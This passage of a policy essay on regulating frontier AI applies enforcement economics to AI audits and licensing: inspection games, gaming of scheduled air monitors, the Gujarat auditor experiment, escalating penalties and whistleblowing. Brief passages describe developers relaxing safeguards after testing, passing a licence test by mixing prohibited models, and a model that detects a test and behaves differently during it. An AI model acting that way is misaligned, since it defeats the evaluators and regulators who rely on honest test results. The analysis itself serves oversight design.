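Even a weak voluntary commitment can show legislators which duties companies are able to carry out. California's legislators relied on this experience in SB 53, recording that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

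A trial run can prevent mistakes in legislation. If ten chemical sellers try out identity checks for two years, they may discover that half the forms ask for information no buyer has, and the legislature can fix this before it fines anyone. Waiting for this kind of evidence leaves the public less protected in the meantime, but acting early may write the wrong rule into law. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because it produces evidence that can inform later policies.

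But a trial run tests only what the participants chose to try. If they kept their promises easy because they expected a law to copy them, their success may be little evidence of how they would handle harder duties. After seven years of practice with the disinformation code, many platforms withdrew from the measures they liked least. Their withdrawal indicated which commitments they were unwilling to let auditors test.

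Legislators also need a way to revise these laws using what they learn. A California department must make yearly recommendations, but only about which models and developers SB 53 covers, not about what counts as a critical safety incident. The state's yearly report on incidents will cover only those that developers or members of the public have reported and officials have reviewed, so an event outside the definition may never appear in it. New York's department can recommend changes to any part of that state's law, but its first report is not due until 2028.

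## Audits, inspections and penalties that resist gaming

Firms adapt to inspections much as they adapt to rules. A firm that knows when the inspector is coming can behave well that day, and a firm that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Inspectors adapt too, and tend to stop visiting firms that comply because a visit that finds nothing looks like wasted money.

### The inspection game

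Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. Suppose a chemical seller can save £40,000 a year by skipping the identity checks it promised to make. An inspector may visit during the year, and a visit always reveals skipped checks. A seller caught cheating loses £200,000. A visit costs the inspectorate £3,000, and catching a cheat is worth £30,000 to it.

| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
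|---|---|---|
| **Seller skips the checks** | Seller −£160,000, inspector +£27,000 | Seller +£40,000, inspector 0 |
| **Seller makes the checks** | Seller 0, inspector −£3,000 | Both 0 |

No fixed pair of choices can last. If the inspector always visits, the seller complies, which makes the visits pointless. If the inspector therefore stays away, the seller cheats, and visits become worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. Let *x* be the chance that the seller cheats and *y* the chance that the inspector visits. The inspector is indifferent when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of a visit:

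£30,000 × *x* = £3,000, so *x* = 10%

The seller is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the saving:

£200,000 × *y* = £40,000, so *y* = 20%

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that each side's probability depends entirely on the other side's payoffs, so the seller's penalty does not appear in the first equation. If the penalty doubles to £400,000, the inspection rate falls to 10%, but one seller in ten still cheats. Heavier penalties make cheating less attractive at first, so inspectors find fewer cheats and make fewer visits, until cheating pays as well as before.

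Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concluded that a government should change the payoffs of the police instead of the penalty. In the example, an inspection method that halved the cost of a visit to £1,500 would halve cheating to 5%. Spengler contrasts Tsebelis's conclusion with Becker's, which was that very high penalties and minimal detection deter crime best. Becker assumed that the government sets the chance of detection, whereas Tsebelis assumed that the police respond to the amount of crime they expect.

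Laboratory experiments reviewed in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) support half of Tsebelis's result. In them, heavier punishment reduces inspection, but offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. In *Does Punishment Matter?* (2007), Pradiptyo rebuilt the game with payoffs based on empirical studies and found that harsher punishment may affect offending. Real sellers probably don't randomise their cheating to keep an inspector indifferent about whether to visit. Heavier penalties are therefore likely to deter some cheating, but less than they would if inspectors kept visiting as often.

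### Announcing the rate but not the dates

Tsebelis's result fails if the inspectorate can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose it announces that it will visit 21% of sellers each year, chosen by lottery, whatever it expects to find. Cheating now saves a seller £40,000 but carries an expected penalty of £42,000, so a seller that compares the two will comply. The inspectorate makes barely more visits than before, but cheating falls from 10% to zero. Heavier penalties also become useful again, because a £400,000 penalty would require a rate of only 11%.

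The commitment is hard to keep once every seller complies, because each £3,000 visit then looks like a waste and somebody will propose cutting the budget. The handbook chapter *Inspection Games* treats an inspector who announces a strategy and sticks to it as a natural part of the theory. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) suggests choosing visits with a "roulette wheel" or similar device whose probabilities others can verify. It also reports the mathematician Michael Maschler's finding that the inspected party then obeys the law for as long as inspections remain. A seller that knows the inspector has used up the year's visits can safely cheat until January, so the inspectorate should keep some in reserve or hide how many it has left.

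Committing to an inspection policy in advance is not always better than deciding case by case. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) compares an agency that investigates every oil spill equally with one that decides after seeing the size of the spill. The flexible agency spends less on minor spills, and polluters have a reason to keep their spills small. Leshem and Tabbach show that flexibility is better when the penalty is low enough, because polluters then hardly react to the inspection rate. Their result assumes that catching an offender undoes some of the harm, for example by making a polluter clean up the oil. The low fines in American AI laws therefore may not favour flexibility when the harm cannot be undone, as with stolen model weights that a developer cannot recall.

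A visit also has to find the fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance of catching a particular fault over *t* audits as

1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)^*t*

where *n* is the number of controls a company has, *m* is the number the auditor checks and *d* is the chance of spotting a fault in a control that the auditor checks. With 20 controls, eight of them checked and an 80% chance of spotting a fault, one audit catches the fault 32% of the time and three audits catch it 69% of the time. The book recommends better detection over more auditors. By the formula, checking ten controls instead of eight would help exactly as much as spotting every fault in the eight, so the recommendation rests on cost. Automated checks can make better detection the cheaper choice. The formula also assumes that the auditor picks the controls afresh each year. If the auditor always checks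 the same eight, a company can neglect the other twelve indefinitely.

### Air pollution on unmonitored days

American air monitoring shows how firms and local governments respond when they know the sampling dates in advance. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes a yearly calendar for monitors that do not run daily, many of which sample every sixth day. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to compare the air around those monitors on sampling days and other days between 2001 and 2013. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so a difference between the days is probably a response to the calendar.

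The satellite recorded 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air had been clean. Sites with daily monitoring had no gap, and at sites where the monitor closed, the gap disappeared. Zou concludes that polluters briefly cut their emissions on monitored days instead of moving them to other days.

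Local governments may have helped reduce pollution on monitored days. The agency's penalties for dirty air apply to whole areas and can block highway funding. Zou found that, across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, public warnings asking residents to reduce pollution were 10% more likely on monitored days. The pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days also tended to be large in areas with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and can adjust their output.

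The EPA's Office of Inspector General followed up with *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covers 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9% higher near monitors that ran every third day when they were off, but the results for monitors that ran every sixth day were inconclusive. Pollution was also about 4% higher near daily monitors when they were off. The schedule cannot explain this, because those monitors were supposed to run every day. Local agencies may have switched them off when they expected bad air, or smoke may have made them fail. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, proposes testing for deliberate shutdowns by checking whether outages coincide with a county's own pollution alerts. The inspector general found a risk of underreporting but no evidence of malice at any particular site.

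The agency agreed to restrict the calendar to the state, local and tribal bodies that run the monitors, and their laboratories. This makes it harder for factories to plan around the calendar, but local governments will still have it, and local governments' warnings were among Zou's clearest evidence of gaming. The agency also agreed to screen its monitors regularly against other measurements, which would help even if everyone knew the calendar. Daily monitoring would remove the gaps, but Zou cites agency figures from 1993 showing that a daily site costs about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one that runs every sixth day.

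An AI developer that expects tests only before a release could relax its safeguards afterwards. An evaluator can prevent this by testing the public version on random dates, through ordinary accounts that the developer does not recognise as the evaluator's.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Surprise does little good if the auditor wants to please the firm. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state certified auditors and could strike them off for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

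Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. The rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
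- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The colleges also measured pollution at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, with 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the colleges' readings. This difference shows that most of the clustering came from the auditors' reports rather than from plants carefully adjusting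 their emissions to comply.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

Plants under the new rules then polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules raise the estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest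 plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped on its own. But the researchers expected most of the parts to depend on one another. For example, an auditor with a fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and an auditor who needs the plant's business next year has a reason to be lenient even if somebody repeats them.

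Assigning auditors may not keep them independent for long. Chinese authorities assign companies to run cities' air monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines cities that later signed other contracts with their assigned companies, and finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time of signing. The title reflects the authors' interpretation that cities were winning over the people who measured their air.

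### Auditing AI developers

Paying auditors from a common fund is the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A regulator could charge each large developer a levy and hire the auditors itself, much as New York makes large developers pay for its new AI office.

Random assignment requires several auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three organisations can test a frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons, each will deal with the same few developers repeatedly and may hope for other work from them. A regulator could ban auditors from taking other work from these developers for several years, as the Chinese evidence suggests it should, but some of the few experts might then choose that work over auditing.

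A second team could repeat a random share of the tests on an AI model, but the results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same pollutants at the same outlets by the same procedure. Two teams testing an AI model may disagree only because they set up the test differently. A bonus for matching the second team might then reward auditors for using the expected method instead of looking for a danger nobody has thought of. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical alternative from the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could do this by hiding a known flaw in a test model. Planted flaws would also keep auditors alert when real ones are rare. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites work by Bova and colleagues that found declining incentives for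 vigilance in AI auditing markets, and the inspection game predicts the same once most developers comply.

Access is the largest difference. An auditor in Gujarat could take a sample from a chimney, but an AI auditor needs the developer to supply the model, and perhaps a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot choose its auditor can still delay a critical one or provide only the public version of the model. The terms of access should be settled before anyone knows who the auditor will be, and the auditor should be free to publish any refusal of access. The auditor also needs to know exactly what the developer has promised, which is another reason to make developers list each change to their frameworks.

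### Escalating penalties

The political scientist John Scholz argued in 1984 that regulators and firms can both gain from cooperating if they deal with each other repeatedly. He said regulators should be lenient with a firm that tries to comply, punish it when it cheats, and become lenient again when it returns to compliance. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) into an enforcement pyramid, in which regulators start with persuasion and move up through warnings, fines and prosecution to the loss of a licence. Firms cooperate with the milder measures partly because they know the regulator can impose harsher ones.

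Suppose an inspector visits every chemical seller once a year and finds every breach. A careful seller breaches the rules by mistake one year in ten, while a careless seller breaches them every year. Under the escalating scheme, a first breach brings a warning, a second in a row brings a £20,000 fine and a third in a row brings an £80,000 fine. After a year without a breach, the seller's next breach counts as a first again.

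| Expected fines over three years | Flat fine of £30,000 | Escalating fines |
|---|---|---|
| Careful seller | £9,000 | £460 |
| Careless seller | £90,000 | £100,000 |

When penalties escalate, careful sellers pay almost nothing and careless sellers pay slightly more than they would otherwise. The regulator can tell the two apart by their records, so it doesn't have to judge anyone's motives.

The best estimate of the effect of escalating fines comes from American air pollution law, under which repeat offenders can become "high priority violators" and face larger fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer modelled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment and fitted the model to the plants' records. They estimated that if the agency ignored a plant's history but collected the same total in fines, the damage from pollution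 would rise by 164%. The agency has never tried this, so the figure depends on how well the model describes plants' response to the threat of future fines. An increase is plausible because, under the current rules, a plant that has just been fined can avoid much larger fines by investing.

### Rare detection and catastrophic breaches

Escalation is much less effective if inspectors seldom catch anyone. If they had only a 5% chance of catching the careless seller each year, the chance of catching it in both years of any given pair of consecutive years would be one in 400, and it would almost never receive more than a warning. The regulator could keep old breaches on the record for longer, but it would still take 40 years on average to catch the seller twice.

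It also fails if the first breach could be a catastrophe, because a warning afterwards comes too late. Even a huge fine may not be enough, because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer £20 million a year and removes a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would do £50 billion of damage. The safeguard is worth having, because it prevents an expected £50 million of damage a year. But if the developer is worth £1 billion, its own expected loss without the safeguard is only £1 million a year, so it saves money by going without.

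A regulator can instead escalate penalties for the smaller failures that make a disaster more likely, such as a skipped test, a late incident report or a monitoring system that staff have switched off. These happen more often and do less harm, so the regulator can begin with a warning. For the most dangerous failures, it needs the power to stop a release or a training run before any harm occurs. A developer could respond by perfecting its paperwork, which is a reason to combine these penalties with checks on outcomes. Such checks reduced harm more than any other feature in He's simulated market.

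### Beating a licence test by mixing models

The tests can also leave a gap. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that cannot look inside an AI model and judges it only by a sample of its results. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that limits its earnings. The more clearly its results differ from those of a non-compliant model, the more it may earn, up to a cap. Ideally, every non-compliant provider would expect to lose money and stay out, and every compliant provider would expect a profit.

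In the researchers' example, each result falls into one of three classes, and the regulator prohibits three patterns of results. A provider has three models that each produce one of the prohibited patterns, and it picks one at random to answer each question.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited model 1 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Prohibited model 2 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Prohibited model 3 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
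| Equal mixture of the three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A naive regulator compares the provider's results with each prohibited model separately. Mixing the three models gives the provider no advantage on a single result, because the mixture produces any given class 33.3% of the time and two of the prohibited models produce it 35% of the time. But over 3,000 results split evenly among the classes, the mixture is about 2,400 times as likely to produce them as the prohibited model that fits them best. The regulator correctly concludes that none of the three models produced the results alone, and grants a valuable licence to a provider that used only prohibited models.

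To close the gap, the regulator must also test against every possible mixture of the prohibited patterns. The licence then never becomes worth more than the fee, because the results exactly fit the equal mixture, which is now on the prohibited list. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can keep out all non-compliant providers and retain all compliant ones only if the set of non-compliant patterns is convex, meaning that any mixture of them is also non-compliant. The set must also include its own boundary. When both conditions hold, a suitable set of licences always exists.

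Many reasonable rules fail this condition. Suppose a model must be more than 80% accurate for each of two groups of patients. One model scores 95% for the first group and 70% for the second, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A provider that picks between them at random scores 82.5% for each group and passes. Singh and colleagues treat this as bypassing the rule, since neither model has improved. But patients in both groups do get 82.5% accuracy on average, so whether the provider has defeated the rule depends on what the regulator wanted. Good average results for each group may have been enough. If the regulator wanted no patient to face a model that is inaccurate for their group, it should test each model separately, which requires more access than a sample of results provides.

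The researchers also tried a licence on two image classifiers, one of which relied on the background of a photograph to identify the bird in it. The other classifier's licence rose to the cap of 250, while the one that relied on backgrounds did not earn back its fee of 15. This approach works best for faults that appear often in ordinary use. A sample of 3,000 answers would probably not include a failure that occurs once in a million. Even a common failure could be missed if the model detects the test and behaves differently during it.

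### Protected whistleblowing

Employees may know about a breach that no sample or inspection would reveal, and a company cannot prepare for their reports as it can for an announced visit. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the main securities regulator. In 82% of the cases where the researchers could identify the employee, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result. The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show how many employees kept quiet.

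Legal protection for employees who report violations can raise the chance of exposure in the earlier compliance inequality. Suppose 20 employees know that a chemical seller is skipping its checks, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one reports it is 18%. If protection raises each employee's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one report rises to 46%. With no fine, the seller in the earlier example would comply once the chance of exposure passed 20%, so protection alone could be enough.

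The seller can respond by telling fewer people. If only five employees know, the chance falls to 14% even with protection. AI companies have legitimate reasons to restrict information about their most capable models, such as preventing theft, so it may be hard to tell when a restriction is meant to hide a breach from regulators. A company can also ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, unless the law makes such agreements unenforceable.

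California protects employees who report violations of SB 53, but this helps mainly when a developer's promises are specific enough for an employee to recognise a breach. Financial rewards can also help. In the fraud study, employees exposed 41% of cases in health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. However, rewards may attract weak claims, and they work poorly where the fine is small.

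### What the tools cost honest firms

An honest firm bears some of the cost of each tool, even if it never breaks a promise.

| Tool | Cost to an honest firm | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspections | Staff time and disruption on a day it cannot plan for | Short visits, with a published yearly rate |
| Assigned auditors and a central fund | Higher fees, and an auditor who may not know the business | A fixed fee, and the right to object to a conflict of interest |
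| Repeated tests | A second team with access to its plant or model | Repeat a random share of tests, not all of them |
| Escalating penalties | A mistake stays on its record | Remove the mistake after a period without breaches |
| Licence tests against all mixtures | It may fail because its results resemble a mixture of bad models | Choose a measure for which this cannot happen |
| Protected whistleblowing | Investigations of mistaken reports, and possible leaks of secrets | A confidential channel to a regulator |

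Some of these costs are easy to estimate. If plants in Gujarat had to finance the central fund themselves, each would pay about 21,000 rupees more for its audit than before. The burden of a stricter licence test is harder to estimate because it falls partly on firms that never enter the market. Singh and colleagues simulated a rule that allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and found that providers with a gap of 0.5 might stay out of the market even though they complied. They also warn that making providers prove compliance may raise the cost of entry and favour large companies.

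Regulators can reduce the burden by visiting firms with good records less often, as escalating schemes usually do. In the inspection game, however, cheating becomes profitable if visits are too rare. A seller that saves £40,000 by cheating and would lose £200,000 if caught has no financial reason to stay honest once the chance of a visit falls below 20%, however good its record.
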